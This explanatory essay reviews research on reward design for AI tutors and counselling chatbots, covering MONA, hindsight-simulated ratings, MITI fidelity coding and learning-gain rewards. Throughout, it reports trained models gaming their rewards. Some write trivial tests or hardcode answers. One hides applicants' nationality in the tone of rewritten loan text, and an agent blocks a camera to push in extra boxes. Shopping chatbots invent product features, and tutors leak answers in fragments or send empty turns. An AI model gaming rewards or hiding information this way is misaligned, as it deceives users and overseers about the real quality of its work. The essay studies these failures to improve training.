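Farquhar and colleagues tested a programming version of this. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a problem described in plain language and wrote ten tests for a solution. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness. The first model then wrote a program and was rewarded for passing its own tests. It could cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial. Researcher David Lindner gives an example in his interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. The model could test only that an empty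 list contains zero items, then write a program that always returns zero.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat. It gave the test-writing step credit for the program's later reward, so the model could earn more by writing tests that were easy to pass. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. MONA trained each step only on its own score, which led to a lower measured reward but better programs on the held-back tests. Both versions had the same rater and both tried cheating during training, so the difference in results comes from the training horizon.

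Filan asked why the MONA version wrote thorough tests, since trivial ones would have scored just as well if the rater rewarded only correctness. Lindner thinks the rater also favored more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't try a rater without this preference. The short horizon seems to have removed the pressure to write easy tests, while the rater's preference encouraged thorough ones. A tutor would need a teacher with similarly good judgment. If she approved of telling and asking equally, the student's rating would decide between them, and the tutor would learn to tell rather than ask.

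The model was already too good at these problems to leave much room for training, so the researchers also told it at the start that it was a bad programmer. They think this affected what it learned.

MONA also prevented multi-step hacking in a loan application setting and a simple grid puzzle. None of the experiments involved teaching or therapy. They show that a shorter horizon can remove an incentive to cheat, but not that a teacher's approval would lead to good lessons.

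### How much of the outcome can the overseer use?

In the loan experiment, the model first rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in its tone. In one case, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, with a language model judging the rewritten text, it didn't learn to do this.

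The researchers then gave each rewritten text to a fixed decision-making model and used the quality of the resulting decision as the approval. The hidden code returned, although training still had a horizon of one step. The approval now depended on the later decision, so the rewriting model could get higher approval by hiding a clue in the text.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, and not on its results. They list six ways of producing it, roughly from safest to least safe. Applied to a tutor, these would be:

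| How the teacher gets her score | What it can reward |
|---|---|
| She predicts whether the reply would help if she taught the rest of the course herself | Methods she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful the reply will be if the tutor continues | Methods she can recognize as useful |
| She asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | Anything the forecaster expects to score well, even if she doesn't know why |
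| She takes over after the reply and teaches a simulated student | Also replies that nudge her toward a bad plan without her noticing |
| The tutor continues with a simulated student | Nearly everything that long-horizon training can, as far as the simulation is realistic |
| The tutor continues with the real student, and she waits for the result | Everything that long-horizon training can |

The main experiments used the second method. It is less restrictive than the first because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have come up with.

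The third method is riskier than it looks. Suppose traders in a prediction market bet on the student's end-of-term rating. If they realize that a persuasive reply will raise the rating, they will bet that it will be high, and the teacher will approve the reply without learning about the persuasion.

### What the overseer gets wrong

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs, but sycophancy has no such simple fix. Suppose the tutor persuades the student so warmly that the student gives the reply a 9, and the teacher mistakes the reply for encouragement and gives it a 6. The total is 15, one point more than the tutor would get for asking a question. The theorem allows this, because the tutor still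 has an incentive to influence both scores. The tutor could explain each reply to the teacher before she scores it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely.

They argue that overseers can catch a bad step more easily than a bad sequence of steps, and advise developers to keep steps small enough to judge accurately. In teaching, however, a small step may be hard to judge on its own, just as one reassurance in a series is. A teacher needs to see the previous thirty-nine hints to know that the fortieth should get a low score.

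Filan raises another objection, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer judges an action by predicting where it will lead, and the prediction may be wrong. In Ngo's example, an AI is writing a book, and the overseer approves the first paragraph because the finished book seems likely to sell, but may not realize that it will be propaganda. Similarly, a teacher who overrates confidence could approve a little more persuasion every week. By the end of term the student would be confident and ignorant, although the tutor never had an incentive to plan this. MONA can't correct a mistake that the overseer makes in every forecast.

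An overseer can also make the opposite mistake and reject something that works. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have had great difficulty learning this move, because no human overseer could have predicted how good it was. Similarly, a teacher who had never heard of interleaving might give a tutor low scores for using it. Its benefit shows up only on later tests, and under MONA the overseer can't use those results to score the tutor's replies.

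Random errors may do less damage. In the grid puzzle, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and push in two. Adding random noise to the overseer's approval made the agent complete the task less reliably. A somewhat longer horizon could make up for this without causing hacking, but the hacking returned when the horizon was too long.

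Approval from a trained model has so far worked much less well in this puzzle. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* used one model to predict whether the agent would do the task as intended and another to predict whether it would cheat. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval. This run had 1,536 training steps instead of about a million. An agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Training the second model also requires examples that someone has already identified as cheating, while MONA is supposed to work even if nobody can identify cheating.

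For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring rather than MONA, because developers can usually still detect reward hacking and fix it. Student ratings aren't a reliable way to reward help whose benefits come slowly, so developers of an AI tutor might want an overseer's forecasts even if they can detect and fix reward hacking.

### Rating after a simulated outcome

An immediate rating often contains a forecast too. A customer who rates a shopping chatbot right after choosing a television is partly predicting whether they will like the television, and the chatbot can make that prediction more favorable by exaggerating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters the consequences first. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, for example whether the television has the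 8K resolution the customer needed, and the rater scores the conversation after seeing this.

The simulation may contain errors. But if the simulating model is never shown what the chatbot said about the television, the chatbot can't get a higher reward by making the television sound better.

In the experiments, a larger language model simulated the people and the outcomes. When trained on immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to invent features, and the simulated customers became more satisfied with the service as their purchases got worse. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and purchases both improved.

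Liang and colleagues then tested two of their chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Participants shopped for a product that met an assigned requirement and had to ask the chatbot about features they couldn't see. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product. A purchase scored −1 if the product was unsuitable and up to 1 if it was suitable and cheap, while buying nothing scored 0.

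| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the second chatbot. However, the participants weren't shopping for themselves, and they found out about their mistakes within the same session. The study shows that hindsight helps people notice a false claim, which is easier than noticing a bad influence on their own lives.

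Farquhar and colleagues object that this approach fixes sycophancy, a single-step problem, but risks bringing back multi-step hacking. Their loan experiment shows how that can happen when the score depends on simulated consequences. For future systems more capable than people, they would rather use forecasts and deal with sycophancy separately, for instance by giving overseers better tools for checking replies. But Liang and colleagues' point also applies to MONA, because an overseer's forecast is a belief that the AI's words can distort, even if the overseer isn't the user.

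Which concern matters more probably depends on the task. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution by talking about it, so a simulation can determine the resolution without using the conversation. But a tutor is supposed to change the student, so a model predicting what the student will know in December has to read the lesson. The tutor could then learn to use whatever wording makes the prediction more favorable. The theory behind hindsight simulation also assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed, which isn't true of many therapy clients.

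As with real outcomes, the rating also depends on which result the rater sees. A simulated exam would lower the rating for persuasion, while a simulated student who feels confident would raise it. Liang and colleagues say that complex, multi-stage situations will need more adaptive simulation.

### Forecasts that learn from the system's own results

Expert forecasts are expensive, so a developer may want to train a model to make them. The obvious training data would be the tutor's past conversations and their outcomes. But if the developer keeps retraining the predictor, the tutor can acquire a hidden long horizon, like the recommenders that Carroll and colleagues describe.

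In an invented example, a tutor gives two lessons, and the student rates the tutor at the end of term. In the first lesson, the tutor can either teach or flatter the student. In the second, it can either teach or plead for a good rating.

| First lesson | Second lesson | End-of-term rating |
|---|---|---|
| Teach | Teach | 8 |
| Teach | Plead | 5 |
| Flatter | Teach | 6 |
| Flatter | Plead | 10 |

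The original tutor nearly always teaches but occasionally tries something else. In its records, flattery in the first lesson usually leads to a rating of about 6, because teaching nearly always follows, while teaching in the first lesson leads to about 8. A new tutor trained on predictions from these records therefore teaches in the first lesson. But the predictor has also learned that pleading with flattered students raises the rating, so on the rare occasions when the new tutor has flattered a student, it then pleads.

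The developer then retrains the predictor on the new tutor's records. Flattery in the first lesson now leads to a 10 because pleading follows it, so the next tutor flatters and then pleads. Each training step scores a single reply, yet after two rounds the tutor carries out a two-lesson plan. If the developer had kept the first predictor, the tutor would still teach in the first lesson.

Farquhar and colleagues use the same mathematics to prove a more reassuring result. If approval accurately measures how well an expert would do from that point on, MONA produces a system that does at least as well as the expert. This is one round of improvement, and further rounds, each based on the latest system's own results, lead toward the best possible long-term score, whether that score comes from teaching or flattery.

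Recommender systems already use this procedure. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes one round of it for a system that appears to consider only one period at a time. The system in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) uses the same logging and training infrastructure as its predecessor. The main change is that the model learns to predict long-term value instead of the immediate response.

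The loop may work less well in practice than in theory. Carroll and colleagues point out that long-term results are hard to predict accurately, that users and their surroundings keep changing, and that real recommenders also filter and reorder their choices. Researchers have not yet measured how much these problems limit a system's influence on people.

A forecast based on general knowledge avoids the loop. A teacher may approve of guiding questions because experiments with other students showed that effort helps, or because a scoring manual recommends them. The scores she gives won't rise when this particular tutor happens to find a new way to get good ratings, but they also won't rise when it finds a better way to teach.

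Some cases fall in between. A predictor fitted once to the records of human teachers can't learn tricks that only the tutor has discovered, but if some of those teachers got good ratings through flattery, it will reward flattery from the start. A teacher might also adjust her scores after seeing each term's results. If she raises the score for flattery just because flattered students gave high ratings, she is doing the same thing as the retrained predictor. She could instead change a score only when she understands why a reply helped and an unaided exam confirms that it did. This would let her learn from results while keeping out methods she can't explain, though none of these studies tested it.

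## Can expert coding of each move serve as the reward?

A teacher who scores an AI tutor's replies could base her scores on a manual of good practice. Psychotherapy researchers have long used such manuals to check whether the therapists in a trial delivered the intended treatment. In this method, called fidelity coding, a trained coder listens to a recorded session and marks the practitioner's individual moves. Used as a reward, the codes would be a kind of non-myopic approval, based on forecasts the manual's writers made when they decided which moves tend to help.

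### What coders mark

Motivational interviewing is a counseling style for people who have mixed feelings about changing a habit, such as heavy drinking. The counselor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing and avoids arguing for the change. Researchers call a client's statements in favor of changing "change talk" and statements in favor of staying the same "sustain talk."

The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) explains how to score motivational interviewing with the MITI code. The coder learns which change the counselor is aiming for, then listens to a random 20-minute segment and gives two kinds of score.

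The coder gives the whole segment four global scores from 1 to 5, for cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk, partnership and empathy. The coder starts each score at 3 and moves it up or down based on an overall impression.

Behavior counts are tallies of ten kinds of move. Three count as adherent to the style: affirming something specific about the client, seeking collaboration (for example, by asking permission to give advice), and emphasizing that the decision is the client's. Confronting the client and persuading without permission count as non-adherent. The other five are persuading with permission, giving information, asking questions, and simple and complex reflections. A simple reflection restates what the client said, while a complex one adds meaning to it.

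Global scores and behaviour counts can give different results. *Assessing treatment fidelity and contamination in a cluster randomised controlled trial* describes a diabetes trial in which sessions meant to include motivational interviewing averaged 4.03 on a global score for the spirit of the method, compared with 2.63 in the control group. But the ratio of reflections to questions, which comes from the counts, was about the same in both groups, so a reward based only on that ratio would have barely distinguished them.

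Other fields have similar tools. The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale has 11 items, including agenda setting, pacing, guided discovery and homework, each scored from 0 to 6. A coder using it could give the counselor credit for asking a client to ride an elevator. In *MathDial* (2023), by Jakub Macina and colleagues, teachers tutored a simulated student and labeled each of their own moves as focusing, probing, telling or generic.

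### An exchange, coded turn by turn

Suppose Omar's doctor has sent him to a counselor to talk about drinking less. The MITI doesn't assign rewards to its codes, so the developer has to choose the weights. In this example, each reflection or adherent move earns 1 point, each non-adherent move loses 1, and everything else earns 0.

| Omar's situation | Counselor's reply | Codes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
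| He has four beers most nights and sleeps badly | "You're worn out, and you're starting to wonder about the beer." | Complex reflection | +1 |
| He mentions that his father drank more | "You should cut down. It will help you sleep." | Persuade | −1 |
| He insists that he has it under control | "Four beers a night is not under control." | Confront | −1 |
| He complains that everyone lectures him | "What you do about it is up to you. Could I share one thought about your sleep?" | Emphasize autonomy, seek collaboration | +2 |
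| He agrees to listen | "I think cutting down would help you sleep. How does that sound to you?" | Persuade with permission, seek collaboration | +1 |
| He mentions two nights without beer last week | "You managed two nights off in a hard week." | Affirm | +1 |

The counselor gives the same advice in the second and fifth replies. The second reply loses a point because the counselor pushes the advice on Omar. The fifth earns one because Omar has agreed to hear it and the counselor asks what he thinks.

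The coder can assign all these rewards as soon as they have read the reply, and none depends on whether Omar liked it. Suppose he announces that he will drink only on weekends from now on, and hopes for congratulations. The counselor could say, "I have a concern about that plan. Could I tell you what it is?" Omar might give this a low rating, but it earns a point because Moyers and colleagues code an almost identical sentence as seeking collaboration. "Way to go!" earns nothing, because their definition of affirming excludes unspecific praise.

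The coder also doesn't need to wait for Omar to respond well. Moyers and colleagues tell coders not to penalize a counselor whose client offers no change talk. CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a page from the research center that developed the code, explains that change talk was left out to keep the code short. Leaving it out helps with training, because a chatbot rewarded for change talk could pressure Omar into saying that he wants to quit.

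However, the MITI doesn't assess whether the counselor's goal is a good one. A counselor gets a high score for steering Omar away from his reasons for drinking, and would get the same score for steering a patient away from good reasons to refuse a medication. Moyers and colleagues say the MITI is of limited use when the counselor doesn't want to influence the client toward any particular goal, or when the goal is just for the client to make a decision. A developer therefore can't use it to determine whether a chatbot should encourage someone to leave a marriage.

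### Do coders agree with each other?

Researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when coders' scores match perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement can be very good, as in *Motivational interviewing competencies among UK family nurse partnership nurses*, where the correlation ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 on 19 recordings.

*Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention* reports that two coders in a weight-loss trial agreed well on how often advisers gave information (0.86) and made adherent moves (0.81), but poorly on non-adherent moves (0.37). One coder counted 8.2 non-adherent moves on average and the other 4.8. *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings* reports that coders at a Swedish laboratory, who complete 120 hours of training,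 had good to excellent agreement on most scores but only fair agreement on non-adherent moves.

These studies used earlier versions of the MITI, which defined some codes differently, but they still suggest a problem for training. A developer worried about manipulation would rely most on the non-adherent codes, because they penalize pressure, yet these may be the codes that coders apply least consistently.

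Global scores can also bunch near the top, as clients' session ratings do. In *Adaptation of the Motivational Interviewing Skills Code to Identify Client Language*, a study of veterans that used a related code, fewer than 5 percent of global ratings were 1 or 2. Coders were usually within a point of each other, but the intraclass correlations for most global scores were poor. When nearly every session gets a 4 or a 5, coders can give similar scores and still disagree about which sessions were better.

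### Does a better score mean a better outcome?

Researchers designed fidelity coding to check what practitioners did. Using it as a reward assumes that sessions with higher scores help clients more, and the evidence for this is weak.

*Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (2010), by Christian Webb, Robert DeRubeis and Jacques Barber, combined 36 studies to test whether outcomes correlate with adherence, meaning how closely therapists followed the treatment, and competence, meaning how skillfully they delivered it. The correlations were 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. Hannah Collyer, Ivan Eisler and Matt Woolgar reviewed therapy for children and adolescents in 2020 and found correlations of about 0.10 for adherence, which was significant, and 0.03 for competence, which wasn't. The working alliance predicts outcomes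 better than either adherence or competence.

Poor agreement between coders probably weakens the measured relationship, but not by much. Random coding errors multiply a correlation by the square root of the coders' reliability. With a reliability of 0.37, the figure for non-adherent moves in the weight-loss trial, a true correlation of 0.12 would be measured as about 0.07.

The narrow range of skill among therapists may matter more. Trials usually select and train their therapists, so few therapists perform badly enough to show the effects of bad technique. Therapists also adjust to their clients. If they follow the manual more closely when a client is struggling, high adherence can be associated with poor outcomes even if adherence helps.

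Studies of motivational interviewing have tested a more specific chain, in which the counselor's moves bring out change talk, which then leads the client to change their behavior. The first step has some experimental support. In *Chasing Change Talk* (2010), Lisa Glynn and Theresa Moyers had counselors alternate within a session between trying to evoke change talk and neutrally analyzing the client's drinking. Clients produced more change talk when counselors tried to evoke it.

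The second step is less certain. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (2018), by Molly Magill and colleagues, combined 36 studies. When a larger share of the counselor's moves fitted the method, a larger share of the client's statements favored change (a correlation of 0.11). Clients with a larger share of these statements later reduced drinking and other risky behavior somewhat more (a correlation of 0.16). If counselors' moves affected behavior only through what clients said, the correlation between moves and behavior would be about 0.02 (0.11 × 0.16). This is a crude estimate, because the two figures come from partly different studies and the moves might help in other ways.

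The amount of change talk alone didn't significantly predict outcomes, but sustain talk predicted worse ones (0.19). The analysis also didn't support the theory that the counselor's empathy and similar qualities explain why the method works. People who are about to change anyway may talk more about changing, so the correlation of 0.16 doesn't show that change talk helps.

Penalizing confrontation may sometimes be a mistake too. In *How Does Motivational Interviewing Work?* (2005), Theresa Moyers, William Miller and Stacey Hendrickson expected moves such as confronting and warning to make clients less involved in the session, but found that they strengthened the link between a counselor's interpersonal skill and the client's involvement. Perhaps clients accept bluntness from someone who clearly cares about them. A fixed penalty for every confrontation can't take the counselor's interpersonal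 skill into account.

Technique probably still matters, since a counselor who shamed and lectured every client would probably do harm. But these findings suggest using the codes as a minimum standard instead of rewarding ever higher scores. The MITI has levels for this purpose, such as an average of 4 on partnership and empathy for good practice. However, Moyers and colleagues base these levels on expert opinion, as the review *From Persuasion to Partnership* also points out. They set no limit on non-adherent moves because they had no data for one.

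### Models that score counselors and tutors

Human coders could not keep up with the number of replies a chatbot produces in training, so a model would have to do most of the scoring. Lyssn, which sells feedback tools for clinicians, already offers automated MITI scores.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, tested how well 16 models recognize good replies in cognitive behavioral therapy. They used 118 cases, some real and some synthetic, each with six sessions. Each model received a summary of the therapy so far and the latest part of the conversation, then judged the original counselor's reply against replies that language models had written to be subtly harmful. The harms came from a list of 21 bad experiences that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope.

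With one harmful alternative, the best model picked the original reply 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With four alternatives, the same model picked the original only 67 percent of the time, and the best result for any model was 73.4 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Training makes the task harder, because the chatbot tries many more than five replies and keeps the ones the judge rates highly.

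Three licensed practitioners checked 200 of the pairs and preferred the original reply in 86, 92 and 94 percent of them. The best model did about as well in pairwise comparisons as the practitioner who agreed least with the benchmark, though on a different set of pairs. The models were better at detecting when a therapist judged or ignored the client than at detecting replies that could leave the client less hopeful or with more problems. Developers would most want to catch this second kind of harm, since clients may also miss it during the session.

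Asking a judge to reason step by step did not fix the problem, and it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with four alternatives from 62.7 to 57.8 percent. Giving the model relevant material on cognitive behavioral therapy raised it to 65.8 percent. Zhou and colleagues also used the judges to choose among 16 new replies, and measured how similar the chosen reply was to a reference counselor's. They did not measure clients' progress, so the benchmark shows whether a judge recognizes replies that practitioners prefer, but not whether those replies help clients.

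*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses such a judge to train a maths tutor with simulated students. After each dialogue, a judge model scores the tutor on eight qualities: accuracy, not giving away the answer, completeness, managing the student's mental load, guiding questions, encouraging students to reflect on their own thinking, adapting to the student, and emotional support. An unfinished dialogue gets no credit on any of them. To keep any single quality from dominating, the training compares several dialogues with the same simulated student on each quality separately, then averages the results.

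A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the trained tutor at 84.2 out of 100, up from 69.1 before training. The score for not giving away the answer rose from 41.1 to 76.5. Experienced teachers also compared dialogues without knowing which tutor was which. They preferred the trained tutor to the original by 66.5 to 33.5 percent, counting ties as half. But they preferred GPT-5.1 to the trained tutor by 57 to 43 percent, although Gemini had scored the two almost equally.

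The judge used in training agreed with teachers on 82 percent of 300 pairs of dialogues. Agreement was 94.3 percent when one dialogue was clearly better and 69.3 percent when the two were close. As a tutor improves, more of the comparisons will probably be close, so the judge may become less reliable.

Chang and colleagues did not test whether real students learned. Their tutor gives away fewer answers than the original, so it might well teach better, but showing this would require a test that students take without help.

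The reward in Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSAGE*, is further from expert coding, even though the system follows a clinical script. It divides a first session of cognitive behavioral therapy into eleven stages, from greeting the client to asking for feedback. At each turn, a trained model picks one of seven intentions, such as "support" or "identify feelings," and a language model writes the reply. The reward for the turn is

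0.5 × relevance + 0.5 × self-disclosure − 0.001 × turns spent in the stage

Relevance measures how well the reply follows from the client's words and fits the goal of the stage. Self-disclosure counts the client's first-person pronouns and mentions of personal matters such as family and work. Omar would get a higher self-disclosure score for saying, "I was angry at my boss, so I had my beers," than for saying, "Maybe the beer is what ruins the sleep," even though the second remark could be more useful.

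With simulated anxious clients, the trained system scored 0.65 for self-disclosure, compared with 0.49 for the best system that had no menu of intentions. But a system that picked intentions from the menu at random scored 0.61, so most of the gain came from having the menu. Self-disclosure is also a poor measure of success because the training rewarded it directly. Training made a clearer difference to how fully the clients' replies met the goals of the stages, where the trained system scored 0.85 and the random one 0.77.

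Six experts rated 18 of the conversations. In two-thirds of the cases, they agreed that the conversation resembled real counseling. Some criticized the counselor for asking too many questions or moving to solutions before acknowledging how the client felt. Zhang and colleagues did not measure any real client's progress, and they warn against using the system with real people.

### Earning the codes without helping

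A chatbot trained on coded moves could learn to produce them even when they don't serve their purpose. Omar's counselor could say "You've thought hard about this. It's your decision. Could I share an idea?" at almost any moment and earn 3 points, more than for any reply in the example. Moyers and colleagues anticipated this problem in human counselors. They tell coders to stop counting an affirmation after the first two or three repetitions, and to lower the partnership score if the counselor asks permission for virtually every comment or sounds insincere. A model that codes each reply separately would miss the repetition.

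*Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (Zhang and Ive, 2025) shows that a model can do very well on one part of a reward without this being much evidence of how good its replies are. Zhang and Ive trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, on dialogues from a television drama about a therapist. For each reply, the model also had to name the emotion the therapist should express, and part of the reward depended on naming it correctly. Its accuracy at this reached 99.34 percent, but its replies shared very little wording with the therapist's (0.0111 on a scale from 0 to 1). This doesn't prove that the replies were bad, since a good reply can use different words. Zhang and Ive combined several rewards because they were concerned that a model could follow scoring rules and still write clinically meaningless replies.

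Coding each move can also miss bad timing. In *Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (1996), Louis Castonguay and colleagues found that, among 30 clients, those whose therapists focused more on how distorted thoughts cause depression improved less. In some sessions where the relationship was strained, therapists seemed to respond by continuing with this technique while the client objected to it. A coder who only checked whether the therapist used the technique would have credited these sessions. DeepSAGE's counselor had a more dangerous version of this problem. When Zhang and colleagues tested it with clients who disclosed abuse or thoughts of self-harm, it kept choosing to identify maladaptive thoughts, since its seven intentions did not include referring clients to emergency help.

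Automated coding adds its own errors, especially for rare moves. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies pressure the client, and an automated coder catches 70 percent of these but wrongly flags 3 percent of the others. It then penalizes 14 replies correctly and about 29 wrongly, so two-thirds of the penalties fall on harmless replies. Training on enough replies can average out random mistakes, but not consistent ones. If the coder always misses the same kind of pressure, the chatbot can learn to use it. Text also lacks the tone of voice that human coders rely on. Moyers and colleagues say that tone and context usually show whether a counselor is confronting a client or reflecting what the client said.

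Many of these errors would be easier to catch if testing used a different judge from training. *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has an AI counselor produce several versions of each session, then trains it on the version that a judge model scores highest. The paper's tests include the MITI and the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, but the tests and the training score follow the same earlier evaluation framework, so a system could improve on both by learning what that framework favors.

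Finally, the value of a move may depend on what comes later. Moyers and colleagues discuss a training tape in which the counselor's first 12 replies acknowledge the client's reasons for not changing (sustain talk), and the client responds with more sustain talk. Later, once the two have built a partnership, the counselor moves the conversation toward change. A reward for reducing sustain talk at each turn would penalize all 12 replies. *Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE)*, by Martin, Moyers and colleagues, provides a separate code for recording such sequences, so that researchers can study which utterances tend to follow others.

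Scoring the whole conversation, as PEARL does, gives the early replies credit for what they made possible. But it also extends the training horizon to the end of the conversation and lets the system learn any multi-step strategy that the judge scores highly. When Chang and colleagues began reinforcement learning, their tutor's dialogues grew from about 7 rounds to 17, and they had to add a length penalty to shorten them again. A developer who wants to keep a horizon of one reply could let the coder read everything said so far but score only the latest reply. The coder would then have to judge, at the twelfth acknowledgment, whether the counselor's patience was about to help, which can't be determined from a tally of moves.

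## Can AI tutors be trained on learning gains?

A learning gain is the improvement in what a student can do unaided, measured by tests before and after teaching. The tests can show whether a tutor's patience helped, which someone coding a transcript often can't predict. Rewarding learning gains would give a tutor credit for a useful question that the student disliked. Unlike the reward in *PEARL*, this reward wouldn't depend on a judge's opinion of the dialogue.

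Reinforcement learning needs far more tests than a school could give. A typical training run of EDUARDO, a method from 2026, uses about 25,600 dialogues, each followed by 16 attempts at a test problem. Researchers therefore mostly train tutors on simulated students, and the results depend heavily on what the simulated student sees during the test.

### Retesting the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor model with a method now known as TutorRL. The tutor discusses a maths problem with a simulated student for up to 16 turns. The student then tries the same problem several times with the whole conversation visible. The solve rate is the share of these attempts that are correct. A judge model also checks whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether its guidance was helpful. The reward is the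 solve rate, minus a penalty λ if any check fails.

The easiest way to raise the solve rate is to tell students the answer, which they can then copy from the conversation. Suppose telling leads to a solve rate of 0.95 and guiding to 0.70. If a judge catches every case of telling, the penalty for telling has to be above 0.25 for guiding to earn a higher reward. If the judge catches only half, the penalty has to be above 0.5. These solve rates are invented, but training with different penalties showed a similar conflict between raising the solve rate and guiding students.

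| Penalty λ | Rise in solve rate (points) | Dialogues that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty tripled the share of dialogues that gave away the answer. Tutors trained with low penalties also got around the rule, for example by breaking the solution into fragments like "2+3=?" that left the student almost nothing to work out.

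Like the practice scores in the Turkish experiment, the solve rate measures what students can do while they have help. The tutor with no penalty has the highest solve rate in the table, but much of it probably comes from copying. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned.

### A new problem, without the tutor's words

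*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) presents EDUARDO, a method that changes the test by giving the student a problem the tutor never discussed. The title refers to the problem every tutor faces in deciding how much to help. Students get stuck with too little help, but they learn nothing if the tutor does the work for them.

In one pair of problems, the lesson problem gives a number m that solves x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and asks for m² − 2m + 1. Since m² − 2m equals 7, the answer is 8. The test problem gives a number r that solves x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and asks for r² − 5r + 10. The same method gives 14, so remembering the 8 doesn't help. A language model wrote 8,671 such variants, and the researchers kept a variant only if the model got the same answer when it solved the problem again from scratch.

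During the test, the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor said, so the student can see only its own side of the conversation. To improve the test score, the tutor has to get the student to write down reasoning that will also work on the new problem.

A dialogue must also pass two checks by a judge model:

- Everything the tutor says must be correct. The dialogue also fails if the tutor leaves a student's mistake standing or gets the student to repeat words the tutor supplied.
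- The tutor must not hand over the solution. It fails if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do. Phrasing the key step as a question doesn't help, so "what do you get when you factor out x?" can fail too.

If either check fails, the reward is −0.2, whatever the student's test score. Otherwise, it depends on the learning gain. Let "before" be the share of correct answers when the student tries the new problem without any lesson, and "after" the share when it tries again following the lesson. Then:

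gain = (after − before) / (1 − before), if the student improved

gain = after − before, if not

Suppose the student solves the problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the lesson and 10 of 16 after it. The score rises from 0.25 to 0.625, which is 0.375 out of a possible 0.75, so the gain is 0.5. The method reduces the reward if the tutor's replies are too long. If each reply is 225 tokens (words or word fragments) and the budget is 150, the method multiplies the gain by 0.8, giving a reward of 0.4.

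The researchers measure the "before" score without the tutor, so the tutor can't make its gain look bigger by confusing the student at the start. But the formula scales improvements and not losses. If a tutor raises one student from 0.75 to 0.875 and lowers another from 0.75 to 0.625, the average score stays the same, but the rewards are +0.5 and −0.125, so the average reward is about 0.19. A developer could avoid this by scaling losses the same way.

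### Why the gain didn't stop the tutor from telling

The test uses a new problem and the tutor's words are hidden, so a tutor trained on the gain alone might be expected to stop giving away solutions. Macina and colleagues tested this by retraining a small version of their tutor three times, leaving out one part of the method each time. A model not used in training then scored the teaching.

| Version | Simulated gain | Gave away the solution | Teaching score (1 to 5) |
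|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 |
| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 3.18 |

The 13 percent in the last row is unreliable because more than a quarter of the tutor's turns in that version reached the student empty, and an empty turn can't reveal anything. The tutor had used up its space in those turns on private reasoning.

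The tutor without the checks gave away the solution about twice as often as the full version, but the gains were almost identical. Hiding the tutor's words made giving away the solution less useful, but still no worse than guiding the student. The simulated student reached a gain of about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it. Some of that gain came from the student's own attempts during the conversation, which it could still see during the test. Two other tutors gave away the solution in 83 and 93 percent of dialogues and still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14.

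A tutor could also move its own words into the student's notes. During development, the researchers saw some tutors tell the student the answer and then ask them to repeat it. Others sent messages with no content and were rewarded for whatever the student managed alone.

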